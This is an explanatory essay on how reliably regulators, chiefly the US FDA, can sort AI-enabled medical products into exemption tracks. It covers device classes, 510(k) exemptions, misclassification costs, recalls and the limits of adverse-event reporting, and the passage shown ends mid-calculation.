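# How reliably regulators can sort AI applications into low-risk exemption tracks

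## How products come to be exempt from review

An exemption track is a rule that lets products of a defined kind reach the market without the examination that similar products must pass. Regulators adopt such rules because premarket review, in which officials examine a product before anyone may sell it, takes time and money, and many of the products are harmless. Officials decide in advance that a category of products doesn't need review, and then don't examine the individual products in it. This works as long as the products in the category are low-risk. Compared with a simple product such as porcelain teeth, that is much less certain for AI software, which can change after sale and fail without anyone noticing.

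Medical devices in the United States provide the longest record for checking how reliably regulators can sort AI applications into low-risk exemption tracks. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has sorted devices into classes under a 1976 law, and its list of authorised AI-enabled devices goes back to 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

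The FDA reviews some AI products that guide doctors' decisions but not others. In September 2026, DeepHealth announced FDA clearance for Chest XRay, which detects and marks suspected abnormalities on chest radiographs. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), the software runs on a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. Before selling it, DeepHealth had to show the FDA that it was substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. The FDA does not review a program that reads a patient's record and recommends a treatment to the doctor, with reasons, if the doctor can review those reasons independently and the program meets a few other conditions. Such a program is not legally a medical device. Yet a bad treatment recommendation can hurt a patient about as badly as a missed abnormality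 on a chest radiograph. The argument for exempting the treatment program is that a doctor who sees its reasons will catch its mistakes, which depends on the doctor at least as much as on the software.

### Three classes, four routes

US law defines three classes of medical device by which controls are enough to give reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective. The FDA (2025) restated these definitions in a December notice. People usually use "low, moderate and high risk" as shorthand for the three classes.

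For class I devices, general controls are enough. These are the duties that every device maker has: registering the business, listing its devices, reporting adverse events, and following the quality-management rules. For class II devices, general controls are not enough, but the FDA knows enough about the device to add special controls, such as performance standards, patient registries, or surveillance after sale. A device belongs in class III when there is too little information to show that either set of controls would be enough, and the device supports life, matters substantially for preventing impairment of health, or presents a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury. A device's class therefore depends on how much is known about it as well as how dangerous it is.

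The class belongs to a device type rather than to an individual product. A device type is a legal category with its own regulation and one or more three-letter product codes. A product that fits the type gets the type's class and any exemption that goes with it.

A device's class does not fully determine its route to market. A maker of an exempt device can sell it without asking the FDA first. For 510(k) clearance, the maker notifies the FDA and waits for it to find the device substantially equivalent to a predicate, an earlier device that is legally on the market and does not itself need premarket approval. The comparison covers intended use (what the maker offers the product for), technological characteristics and performance testing. De Novo classification is for devices of low or moderate risk that have no predicate. Premarket approval, or PMA, is the strictest route and normally requires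 clinical evidence.

| Route | What the maker must do | AI-enabled devices, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Meet the general controls, plus any special controls for the type | Outside the FDA's list |
| 510(k) clearance | Show substantial equivalence to a predicate | 1,553 (96%) |
| De Novo classification | Show that controls can keep a novel device reasonably safe and effective | 40 (2.5%) |
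| Premarket approval | Supply clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness | 21 (1.3%) |

*The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counts 1,614 devices on the FDA's list, up from 1,451 a year earlier. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them and cardiology for another 154. The total was still current in late November 2026, when *CDRH New* (2026), the update log of the FDA's device centre, showed that the list was last revised on September 4. The share of devices that go through 510(k) has hardly changed. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* also put it at 96% in July 2025, when the list had 1,247 entries.

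According to PRIA's *FDA Gives Radiology Detection Software a Regulatory Middle Ground*, a summary by a policy-tracking site, a device that the FDA puts into class II through a De Novo decision can serve as a predicate, so later makers of the same type can use the less burdensome 510(k). The forty De Novo devices have therefore made that route available to a number of the 1,553. The FDA's log for October 29 to November 4, 2026 shows more classification orders, for AI that reads cervical cytology slides, for software that helps doctors assess suspicious skin lesions, and for two other kinds of diagnostic or prognostic software. The formal order can come long after the decision. The Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026) took effect in June 2026 for a classification that had applied since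 February 2023.

The 96% is a share of reviewed products, so it does not show how much medical AI reaches patients without review. When the FDA launched the list, it said the list covered devices with a 510(k), a De Novo grant or a premarket approval, and was not comprehensive. An AI product that is exempt by type, or that is not legally a device, will not be on it.

The available figures for devices of all kinds are coarser. Most class I and some class II devices are exempt from 510(k), according to *FDA to exempt five more unclassified devices from premarket notification*, published by RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs. Brennan (2017), in *FDA Finalizes List of 1,003 Class II Device Types Exempt From 510(k)*, reported that the FDA had put just over a thousand class II types on a single exemption list. In *Medical devices*, a rule on class I exemptions, the FDA "reserved"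 certain class I types, which still need a 510(k) because their use is substantially important in preventing impairment of health or because they present a potential unreasonable risk.

A product exempt from 510(k) review usually skips a comparison with an earlier device and a review of its test results, but rarely a clinical trial. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the medical literature for studies of every AI-enabled device that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices had a link to a registered prospective trial, and for only 3 had anyone measured outcomes that matter to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Such a search will miss unregistered trials, but there would have to be a great many of them to change this conclusion.

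### The test for exempting a class II type

Congress lets the FDA exempt a class II device type from 510(k) review if that review is not necessary to assure the type's safety and effectiveness. The test is whether review adds assurance beyond what other controls already provide, so a device with real hazards can qualify if the hazards are well understood and a performance standard addresses them.

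The FDA can propose exemptions itself, and under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 it is supposed to publish a list of candidates at least every five years. Any interested person can also petition for one. In either case the agency must publish a notice and take comments for at least 60 days, and for a petition it must issue its decision within 120 days of the notice. According to the FDA, a petition counts as granted if the agency doesn't respond within 180 days. In October 2025 the radiology AI company Harrison.ai petitioned for a partial exemption covering several types of image-reading software, and the FDA refused on April 1, 2026. Going by the dates in Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, the petition would have been granted automatically a little under three weeks later if the FDA hadn't responded.

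In deciding whether review is necessary, the FDA generally considers four factors:

1. The device has no significant history of false or misleading claims, or of risks that come from its inherent characteristics.
2. The characteristics that make it safe and effective are well established.
3. If the device changes in a way that could affect safety or effectiveness, users will readily detect the change before it does harm (by looking, or through routine testing), or else the change will not materially raise the risk of injury, wrong diagnosis or ineffective treatment.
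4. Changes to the device are unlikely to move it into a different class.

The FDA has used the same factors since 1998 to decide whether to exempt a device type from review. *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID–19 Public Health Emergency* (2021) restated them and withdrew a proposal to exempt 84 device types that had been drafted without considering them. The factors have no assigned weights or numerical threshold, so two careful officials could disagree about the same device. The FDA also considers its own experience with the device type, studies of how such devices perform, and whether it can narrow the exemption.

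In February 2026 the FDA (2026) proposed to exempt 24 class II device types from review. Thirteen, including blood pressure cuffs and porcelain teeth, would be subject only to the general limits that apply to every exempt class II type. The other eleven would also have to meet extra conditions, several of which exclude software. An electronic stethoscope would be exempt if it only amplifies, filters and transfers sound, and has no algorithms or diagnostic outputs such as murmur detection. A sharps container must have no software or electronic components. A powered breast pump must have no wireless connection, mobile app or port for updating its software.

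The notice gives no reason for the stethoscope conditions, but the factor about detectable changes partly explains them. A doctor can hear when the amplifier deteriorates, but if a murmur-detecting algorithm begins to miss more murmurs, each miss looks exactly like a healthy heart, and the doctor at the bedside has nothing to compare it with. Detecting the decline would require checking many cases against a better test. This is probably the hardest of the 1998 factors for diagnostic AI to meet. Diagnostic AI can also have difficulty meeting the requirement for well-established characteristics, because its developers may be unable to say which features of an image the model relies on.

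Congress has made it easier to modify devices that do go through review. Since 2022, a maker has been able to include a predetermined change control plan in its submission, describing the modifications it intends to make and how it will assess them. Once the FDA has reviewed the plan and authorised the device, the maker can carry out those modifications without a new submission, as the Congressional Research Service explains.

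### Duties and limits that survive the exemption

A 510(k) exemption waives only the 510(k) requirement, so the maker of an exempt device must still register, list the device, report adverse events and follow the manufacturing rules. These duties help justify the exemption. The FDA said in 2021 that its finding that review is unnecessary for a type of device rests partly on the assurance provided by controls such as good manufacturing practice. If those controls work badly for some kind of product, the case for exempting it is weaker, even though the exemption stays in force.

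The regulations also limit which devices are exempt from review, and the general limits apply across whole groups of device types. An exemption covers only devices with existing or reasonably foreseeable characteristics of products already on sale within the type, so a maker who adds something quite new has to file a 510(k). A different intended use also ends an exemption, according to MedDeviceGuide, a compliance guide for manufacturers.

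The FDA uses partial limits to exempt only some devices within a type, when the four factors favour exemption for those devices but not for the others. The FDA's February 2026 notice gives the example of the uterine tenaculum, a gynaecological instrument. The agency proposed to exempt the manual version because it is simple and its characteristics are well established. A powered version would stay under review because its more complex design carries additional risks. The exempt version would get a new product code to distinguish it from the powered one. Anyone who later wants to compare the safety of exempt and reviewed devices will need that code.

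### Who decides that a product needs no review

The FDA decides which device types to exempt. It makes each decision in public for a whole category, under the statutory test and after taking comments. It began this process again in May 2026 with *Medical Devices; Exemptions from Premarket Notification* (2026), which announced the agency's intent to exempt certain clinical toxicology tests.

AI products can also avoid review because Congress has excluded them from the legal definition of a device. The Cures Act excluded software for running a health facility's administration, encouraging a healthy lifestyle without reference to disease, keeping patient records, and storing or displaying certain data. It also excluded decision-support software that meets specific criteria, like the treatment program described earlier. Exclusion goes much further than an exemption by device type, because the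 FDA has authority only over software functions that meet the definition. It cannot require the maker of an excluded program to register, follow the manufacturing rules or report injuries, whereas the maker of a blood pressure cuff would keep all of those duties under the February proposal. The FDA does have some influence over which products are excluded, because it publishes guidance on how it interprets the definition. The Congressional Research Service describes its latest guidance on wellness products and decision support as somewhat deregulatory.

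Enforcement discretion is the FDA's choice not to enforce a requirement that still applies in law. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the agency announced that it did not intend to object if makers of already cleared ventilators made certain modifications without a new 510(k). The requirement still applied, and the FDA stressed that it could still act against a maker. Enforcement discretion is quick to set up because it leaves the legal requirement unchanged. The FDA also uses it for unclassified devices, which it has never placed in any class and which the statutory procedure for class II therefore does not cover. In June 2026 the agency issued *Intent to Exempt Certain Unclassified Medical Devices from Premarket Notification Requirements* as guidance, without taking comments first. The update added five product codes, including eye cups and acupressure devices, for a total of 13. Until it formally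 exempts these devices, the FDA does not intend to enforce the 510(k) requirement for them, according to PRIA's *FDA Makes It Easier to Sell Some Unclassified Gadgets*.

Eye cups pose little risk, but the FDA seems to be taking a similar approach to AI. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), a digital-health blog's account of reporting by the news site STAT, describes a federal pilot that lets manufacturers supply generative AI devices to patients first and prove their safety later. Mesko found no device on the official list in September 2026 that used generative AI or a large language model, but the list covers only authorised devices, so patients may still be using devices that do.

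Under self-classification, Congress or the regulator writes the conditions for exemption, and the developer judges whether its own product meets them, usually with no official check before sale. The Congressional Research Service observes that developers can find it hard to determine whether their software is a device at all, and the FDA has published guidance and other resources to help. The EU's AI Act also leaves some comparable judgements to developers.

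Self-classification overlaps with the other routes to exemption. Whoever wrote the exemption, the maker nearly always decides whether a particular product fits it, because an exempt product involves no submission. This is easy for a blood pressure cuff but harder for a chatbot that talks to people about their sleep, mood and medication. The chatbot's developer might describe it as a wellness product or as a treatment for a disease, and that choice strongly affects whether the FDA ever sees it.

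## What it means to put a product in the wrong risk category

A product such as the sleep-and-mood chatbot can end up on the wrong track in two ways. In a false exemption, a product goes onto the exemption track although its risk justified review. In a needless review, officials review a product whose risk didn't justify the cost and delay. Both definitions depend on the product's risk, not on what happens later. Exempting a dangerous product is therefore a false exemption even if the product never hurts anyone. If a product passes review and then injures patients, it was still on the right track, even if the review was poor.

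### Consistency and validity

A risk category is consistent if different assessors would sort the same product the same way, and valid if the products on the exemption track actually do less harm than the others. Consistency is much easier to measure, because it takes only two assessors and a set of product descriptions. Measuring validity requires knowing which products are dangerous, and regulators use categories largely because they don't know that in advance.

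In *Medical Mobile App Classification* (Nwe, Larsen and colleagues, 2020), two researchers independently sorted all 76 apps in the British National Health Service's app library into four tiers. NICE, a British health-standards institute, had defined the tiers by what an app does, from making the health system more efficient up to treating or diagnosing patients. Higher tiers require stronger evidence, so the tiers work somewhat like review tracks. The researchers disagreed about 34 apps (45%). Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.32.

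Nwe and colleagues attributed six of the 34 disagreements between the two researchers to human error, and the rest to the tiers or the apps' descriptions. A mindfulness app, for example, falls in one tier if it helps people manage anxious feelings and another if it treats an anxiety disorder, though it does the same thing in both cases. If every app has one correct tier, at least one researcher was wrong in each disagreement, so at least 34 of their 152 decisions (22%) were mistakes. Assessors have similar trouble with EU law. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026), three of five experts put one system in the high-risk category, one thought it was prohibited and one couldn't tell.

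Careful assessors can agree completely on a product's risk category and still be wrong. Two researchers both put Cypher, an app for sharing thoughts anonymously with other users, in the second-lowest tier because it was a communication app. Nwe and colleagues thought its potential for harm was closer to that of the top two tiers, since similar online communities can affect patients badly. They also considered a calculator that works out body mass index from height and weight, which could fall into the highest tier as a clinical calculation that affects care and would then need a high-quality intervention study. Cypher's classification resembles a false exemption, and the calculator's would resemble a needless review.

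More detailed rules can make classification more consistent without necessarily making it more accurate. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports that detailed written definitions, applied by panels of language models, cut disagreement between models by up to a factor of 57 when they labelled conversations. But a rule that exempted every program whose name begins with a letter from A to M would be even more consistent, and it would ignore risk. Doctors who judged whether an app could seriously hurt someone would probably disagree about many borderline apps but still send most of the worst ones to review.

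### Why the spread of risk matters

One false exemption, for surgical staplers, lasted about three decades. The FDA classified staplers in 1988 under "manual surgical instrument for general use", a class I type, and exempted them from review the following year. Assessors would easily have agreed that a hand-operated stapler is a manual surgical instrument, but the type also covered staplers that surgeons use inside the body to cut through organs and join tissues.

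According to *Statement from Jeffrey Shuren, M.D., J.D.*, by the head of the FDA's device centre, the agency received more than 41,000 reports about internal staplers and their staples from January 2011 to March 2018, including more than 9,000 of serious injuries and 366 of deaths. These counts don't give a rate, since surgeons use staplers in a great many operations, and a report doesn't prove that the stapler was at fault. Still, an advisory panel unanimously recommended moving internal staplers to class II. The FDA did so in October 2021 with *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers* (2021), which separated internal from external staplers and required review of the internal ones.

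The average manual surgical instrument may well have been safe enough to exempt, but the variation in risk among instruments was a problem. Suppose that in each of two categories 1% of products are hazardous. In the first, every product has the same 1% chance of being hazardous, so the regulator has no reason to treat any product differently. In the second, a recognisable tenth of the products have a 10% chance and the rest have none, so the regulator can review that tenth and exempt everything else. A regulator who looked only at the average would exempt both categories or neither.

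In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (1997) gives the general principle that the more harm varies among the acts a law covers, the more it is worth distinguishing between them, provided the information isn't too expensive. The FDA's proposed split between manual and powered uterine tenacula follows the same logic, and it works because officials can see whether an instrument has a motor. Knowing that some products are dangerous doesn't help regulators draw the line if nobody can tell which ones they are before sale.

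### Why regulators accept some errors

A simple category can be the right choice even though it will contain some mistakes. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared laws whose content is decided before people act (rules) with laws whose content is decided afterwards (standards). For example, a rule might list the substances that a factory may not release into the water, while a standard would forbid releasing "hazardous" substances and leave a court to decide which substances qualify.

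Writing a list costs the regulator more than writing a general standard, because somebody has to do the studies first, but the regulator pays for them once and the savings recur each time somebody uses the list. Kaplow therefore favours rules for frequent activities, such as disposing of dry-cleaning fluid, where many small businesses would otherwise each have to work out the effects for themselves. Standards do better when cases vary so much that any particular one is rare. People also comply better with rules, since they can find out beforehand what the law requires. However, a rule will catch some harmless conduct and miss some harmful conduct, which on an exemption track means needless reviews and false exemptions.

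The comparison changes for products that need permission before sale. Kaplow points out that licensing may remove the difference between deciding before and after the activity, because the decision comes first anyway. The regulator still has to choose whether to decide once for a whole class or separately for each applicant. Deciding once suits blood pressure cuffs, which are numerous and much alike. AI applications are also numerous, but they vary a lot and change quickly, so a rule written for them may need replacing after less use. Kaplow treats the amount of detail as a separate choice, so a rule for a whole class can still divide it as finely as the regulator's resources allow.

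### An invented example

In a made-up example, developers want to sell 1,000 applications, of which 40 are hazardous and 960 are safe. The regulator's sorting rule sends 80% of the hazardous ones to review and 90% of the safe ones to the exemption track.

| | Exempt | Reviewed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Safe | 864 | 96 | 960 |
| Total | 872 | 128 | 1,000 |

Of the 872 exempt applications, 8 (0.9%) are hazardous. A regulator could truthfully say that more than 99% of exempt products are safe, even though a fifth of all the hazardous products have escaped review. The percentage is low largely because hazards were rare to begin with. Exempting every application would still give a track that was 96% safe.

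The rule also produces 96 needless reviews, three for every hazardous application it sends to officials. Even so, a quarter of the reviewed applications are hazardous, compared with 4% of the whole group.

Catching 80% may be a reasonable assumption. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) reports that an automated system found 88% of the scenarios labelled high-risk under the EU's AI Act, and that 82% of the scenarios it flagged had that label. But these labels are legal categories, so the result shows how well software can apply the Act's definitions. The share of harmful products it would catch could be much lower.

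### When an exemption is worth it

Whether eight escaped hazards are acceptable depends on what it would cost to catch them. A simple test is to exempt a group of products when

p × d × H < C

where p is the chance that a product in the group is hazardous, d is the chance that review would catch the hazard, H is the harm averted by catching it, and C is the cost of reviewing one product, including the cost of delay. The left side is the expected harm that one review would prevent.

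Factories have long used a similar calculation. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* explains the all-or-none rule of the quality expert W. Edwards Deming. Under certain conditions, the cheapest policy is to inspect either every part or none, depending on the fraction of defective parts, the cost of inspecting one and the cost of repairing a final product that contains a bad one. The exemption test adds d because officials reading a submission will miss some hazards.

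Suppose d is 0.5, H is $20 million and C, the cost of a review, is $200,000. On the sorted exemption track, p is 8/872, so a review would prevent about $92,000 of expected harm per product. That is less than the review costs, so the exemption is worthwhile. If the regulator exempted the whole category without sorting, p would be 4% and a review would prevent $400,000 of expected harm per product, so the exemption would not be worthwhile. The break-even value of p is 2%, and sorting brings p below it.

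Estimates of the real C vary widely. In January 2021 the FDA's parent department cited a 2014 estimate of $100,000 to prepare and submit a 510(k), and a 2010 survey in which companies put the cost of the clearance process at more than $4 million. Most respondents were developing innovative products that needed clinical data. The department argued that even if the survey overstated the cost tenfold, a firm could still spend $400,000. In the example, the sorted track only just passes at $100,000, and exempting the entire category breaks even at $400,000.

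The other quantities are harder to estimate. The department used low counts of adverse-event reports for each device type to justify the 84 exemptions that the FDA later withdrew. The FDA objected that the department had relied solely on these counts and that the list included a ventilator for home use. The counts are also hard to use in the exemption test because review had been in force for nearly all of the ten years they covered. A low count could mean that the devices were harmless (a low p) or that review had been stopping the harmful ones (a high d), and these would support opposite decisions.

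The legal test for class II devices is also different. The FDA's four factors mostly concern p and whether users would notice a problem before it did much harm. None of them concerns C. Many people would defend leaving C out, since the maker bears most of the cost of a review and patients bear most of the harm from a missed hazard. The exemption test adds that cost and harm together regardless of who bears them.

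### When developers adapt

Deming's rule takes the fraction of defective parts from past deliveries. This is reasonable for metal parts, which don't change in response to the inspection policy, but developers who know where the line between risk categories is can redesign a product, drop a feature or describe the same product differently. A developer selling a general-purpose model under a narrow stated purpose may only need to change the description to move it into a lower-risk category.

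Suppose that after such changes the sorting rule catches only 40% of the hazardous applications but still passes 90% of the safe ones. The exemption track now holds 888 applications, 24 of them hazardous, so p is 2.7% and the expected harm is about $270,000 per product, which means the exemption now fails the test.

| Policy | Hazardous products exempt | Preventable harm per exempt product | Reviews plus preventable harm, all 1,000 |
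|---|---|---|---|
| Sort, catching 80% | 8 of 872 | $92,000 | $106 million |
| Sort, catching 40% | 24 of 888 | $270,000 | $262 million |
| Exempt everything | 40 of 1,000 | $400,000 | $400 million |
| Review everything | None | None | $200 million |

The last column adds the cost of the reviews to the harm that further reviews would have prevented. It leaves out the hazards that officials would miss anyway, which are the same under every policy. Sorting has the lowest total before developers adapt, but reviewing everything would have a lower total afterwards. The exemption is worthwhile only if sorting catches at least 23 of the 40 hazardous applications.

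A regulator could easily miss the change, because the number of exempt products has grown by only 16, or less than 2%, while the number of hazardous ones among them has tripled. Data from before the exemption wouldn't help much, because the exemption gave developers a reason to change their products.

Clearer rules may make this better or worse. Nwe and colleagues worry that ambiguous tiers give developers more chances to choose a lower one. Kaplow notes that in areas such as tax evasion, spelling out the law in advance can help people get around it. The same rule can have both problems if its wording is vague about some products and easy to satisfy on paper for others. A category boundary based on something expensive to change, such as whether a surgical stapler goes inside the body, is probably safer than one based on what the maker writes on the box.

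### Rare catastrophes and delayed access

The exemption test is least trustworthy when p is tiny and H is enormous. Suppose that an analysis puts the chance of a product causing a $1 trillion catastrophe at one in a billion. With d still at 0.5, a review would prevent $500 of expected harm, and the product passes easily. But the analysis could be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, split the probability of a catastrophe X according to whether the argument about it is sound (A) or not (¬A):

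P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A)

The analysis estimates only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. In the paper's example, this is one in a billion. The example also assumes a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The overall chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the original estimate. In the exemption test, this raises the expected harm from $500 to about $500,000, so the product should go to review.

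A one in a thousand chance of a flaw in a safety argument is, if anything, an underestimate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of medical journals in which 0.1% to 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. A second, independent argument for safety would reduce the problem but couldn't remove it.

One objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that anyone could then force a product into review by imagining a big enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That may be a good answer for the most powerful AI systems, but it doesn't help with a sleep app. A better answer for ordinary products is that d may be very small. The FDA's parent department quotes an old figure of 20 hours for the average 510(k) review, and officials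 who spend that long comparing a product with its predecessor seem unlikely to find a one in a million failure. If d were one in a thousand, the expected harm averted would fall to $1,000 and the exemption would pass again. The catastrophe would be just as likely, so a regulator worried about it would need some control other than this kind of review.

Harm from delayed access belongs in C, and it can be large enough to reverse the result. The companies in the 2010 survey reported an average of 10 months from filing to clearance, against an FDA goal of 90 days. If a product would prevent $1 million of harm a year and its submission costs $100,000, a 90-day delay brings C to about $350,000 and a 10-month delay brings it to about $930,000. With the 10-month delay, even exempting the whole unsorted category would pass. Regulators may well underweight this harm, since a patient who went without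 a product has no device failure to report.

For most AI-enabled devices, delay probably does less harm than that. A 510(k) device has a predicate, so patients can often use something similar while they wait. Delay also harms patients only if the device would have helped them, and Lunde's search suggests that hardly anyone has tested for that.

Needless reviews can also delay other products. AdvaMed (2026), the device makers' trade association, argues that exemptions let the FDA concentrate on higher-risk technologies. Its members save money from exemptions, but the argument is sound, if incomplete, and Congress gave much the same reason in 1997. If the regulator in the example reviewed everything, it would have to examine 1,000 applications instead of 128 to find hazards in 40. Unless it hired more reviewers, each review would have to be quicker or start later, so d would fall or C would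 rise.

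## What recalls and adverse-event reports can measure

To apply the exemption test, a regulator has to estimate how likely a product is to be hazardous. For US medical devices, most of the public evidence on this comes from recalls and reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions. Both depend on somebody noticing that a device has gone wrong, which is usually easier with a ventilator than with a program that reads X-rays.

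### How a recall starts

A recall can leave a product on the market. The FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* defines a recall as a company's removal or correction of a product that breaks the law badly enough for the agency to take legal action. Many recalls are corrections, such as a repair, a new label or an inspection, and the device stays where it is. For software, the correction will often be a new version. *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, gives the example of an insulin pump recall that may change only the software that calculates the doses.

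A device maker that begins a correction or removal to reduce a risk to health has 10 working days to tell the FDA. Officials then evaluate the hazard, considering for example whether the device has already hurt anyone and how serious the harm could be, and assign the recall to one of three classes. The maker can act before officials classify the recall, which took them 32 business days on average for the most serious class in fiscal year 2024.

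| Recall class | Harm the product could do | GAO's example | Recalls, fiscal years 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | Blood-pump catheters that pierced the wall of the heart | 350 (9%) |
| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm | Joint replacement parts in defective bags | 3,468 (88%) |
| III | Harm unlikely | Breathing circuit with the wrong expiry date on its packaging | 116 (3%) |

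Recall classes are numbered in the opposite order from device classes, so a class I recall is the most serious kind, although a class I device is the least risky. Class III recalls are probably undercounted because makers have to record them but not report them.

Nearly all recalls are voluntary. Of the 3,934 that GAO counted, makers identified the problem in 3,788 (96%) and the FDA in 145. The agency formally requested one recall and ordered none. It has ordered only four since it gained that power in 1990, the last in 1992. Some recalls classed as voluntary began only after the FDA had told the maker that its product broke the law. Even so, the number of recalls depends mostly on how hard makers look for defects and how readily they admit to them.

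### How reports reach MAUDE

MAUDE is the FDA's public database of reports about medical devices. Makers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to. They must also report any malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*). Hospitals must report device-related deaths to the FDA and serious injuries to the maker. Doctors and patients can report problems voluntarily. FDA officials told GAO that they receive 2 to 4 million reports a year.

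The number of reports can differ from the number of accidents that devices caused. A hospital and a manufacturer may each report the same event, and a single summary report can cover many events. As with the stapler reports, the device may not have caused the event. In *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, the FDA warns against using the reports to calculate event rates, track them over time or compare devices.

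The reason is easier to see if the number of reports is written as a product:

reports = units in use × uses per unit × event rate × chance that someone recognises the event × chance that someone reports it

A regulator deciding on an exemption mostly wants to know the event rate, but MAUDE supplies only the number of reports. Two devices with very different event rates can have the same number of reports.

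| | Infusion pump | Image-reading program |
|---|---|---|
| Units in use | 2,000 | 200 |
| Uses per unit | 500 | 10,000 |
| Event rate per use | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Events | 100 | 2,000 |
| Chance of recognition | 80% | 5% |
| Chance of reporting, once recognised | 25% | 20% |
| Reports | 20 | 20 |

The program goes wrong ten times as often per use as the pump, and twenty times as often in total.

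### Units, uses and event rates

Researchers who want a rate from MAUDE have to find the number of units elsewhere. *An Analysis of the Food and Drug Administration Manufacturer and User Facility*, a study of magnetically lengthened spinal rods, found 1,016 adverse events, but the manufacturer did not say how many children had the rods. The researchers took a 2019 figure of 3,000 patients worldwide, guessed that another 3,000 had received the rods since then, and estimated about one event for every six children. Most children have two rods, so the rate per rod is about half as high.

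A unit is harder to define for software than for hardware. A single licence might cover one computer or a whole group of hospitals, and many people may download an app and open it only once. Uses should be easier to count, since a program can log every image it reads. But MAUDE contains no information on how often anyone uses a device, so the maker's logs don't help outsiders.

Software's event rate can also differ a lot between places. Babic and colleagues point out that a program trained on one population may perform poorly on another, and can get worse as the patients or their diseases change. A new version can change the rate at every hospital within days. An average over ten years of reports would then mix different versions and patients, and might not describe any version now on sale.

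### Errors that nobody recognises

When a pump stops, an alarm sounds or a nurse notices. A missed tumour or heart murmur draws no attention at the time. The tumour may be found a year later at another hospital, where doctors could reasonably assume it developed in the meantime.

Some errors can't be recognised from a single case. Babic and colleagues describe a program that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, nobody can tell whether the program malfunctioned, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives the same 80% to a hundred patients and only 30 have the disease, something is clearly wrong, but somebody has to put the hundred cases together to find out, and adverse-event reports mostly describe individual cases. Doctors may also ignore a program they find useless, and few people would think to report that as a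 malfunction.

Wrong readings can pass for normal ones on conventional devices too. *Unrecognized maternal heart rate artefact in cases of perinatal mortality* describes a search of MAUDE for deaths between 2009 and 2019 in which a fetal monitor had probably picked up the mother's heartbeat instead of the baby's. The search retrieved 117 reports. Without the full trace and medical history, it was difficult to say definitively whether the error had occurred and contributed to the death. These cases came to the FDA's attention because a baby had died, and the same wrong reading before a healthy birth would probably never have produced a report.

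### Events that nobody reports

People often don't report the events they do recognise. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of about 5,000 health professionals. About 45% had come across an adverse event involving a device, and 17% had ever reported one. The surveys varied widely, so these averages are rough. The share of events reported is probably much lower than these figures suggest, because someone who reported one event out of ten would still count among the 17%.

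Hospitals report far more when the FDA actively seeks reports. In an update to *Medical Device Reporting* (1997), GAO compared reporting before and after the FDA set up MedSun, a network of more than 350 health care facilities, to overcome under-reporting. The FDA had been receiving 0.045 reports per hospital, and it received about 7.5 per hospital per year from those in the network. If both are yearly figures, reporting increased more than 160-fold. Hospitals in the network may be unusually conscientious, but a difference in accident rates is unlikely to explain an increase this large.

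*Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality* cites the lowest estimate, a finding that only about 0.5% of adverse device events in Australia are officially reported, but notes that people report deaths more often than other events.

Makers also fail to report, though the law requires it. GAO (1989) found that only about a quarter of the makers that the FDA expected to report did so in any given year. Compliance may well have improved since, but in 2023 an FDA inspector discovered that a warming blanket for hypothermia patients had burned people's skin and that its maker had not reported the burns. MAUDE had no record of the burns before the inspection. The maker recalled the blanket in December 2024. Makers of software that Congress has excluded from the definition of a device have no duty to report, so one would expect an empty record whether or not the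 software is safe.

Reports that do arrive may be filed under the wrong heading. *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse* (2021) used a language-processing program to search MAUDE for words suggesting that a patient had died, and researchers then read a sample of the results. They estimated that about 31,552 reports of deaths, 17% of the total, were filed under "injury", "malfunction" or another heading. A few of these may be classified correctly, since the FDA wants a report classified as a death only if the device may have played a part, but it also wants that heading used when the cause of death is unknown.

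Misfiling matters more if officials don't read every report. According to the 2021 study, deaths are the only category in which the FDA routinely reviews all reports, but the FDA says it reviews every report it receives. Reviewing 2 to 4 million reports a year would mean roughly 5,500 to 11,000 a day, so many of the reviews must be brief.

### What it means to have no reports

Zero reports are some evidence of safety, and simple statistics show how much. Suppose that each use of a device has the same independent chance r of causing an event. The chance of seeing no events in n uses is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%:

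(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n

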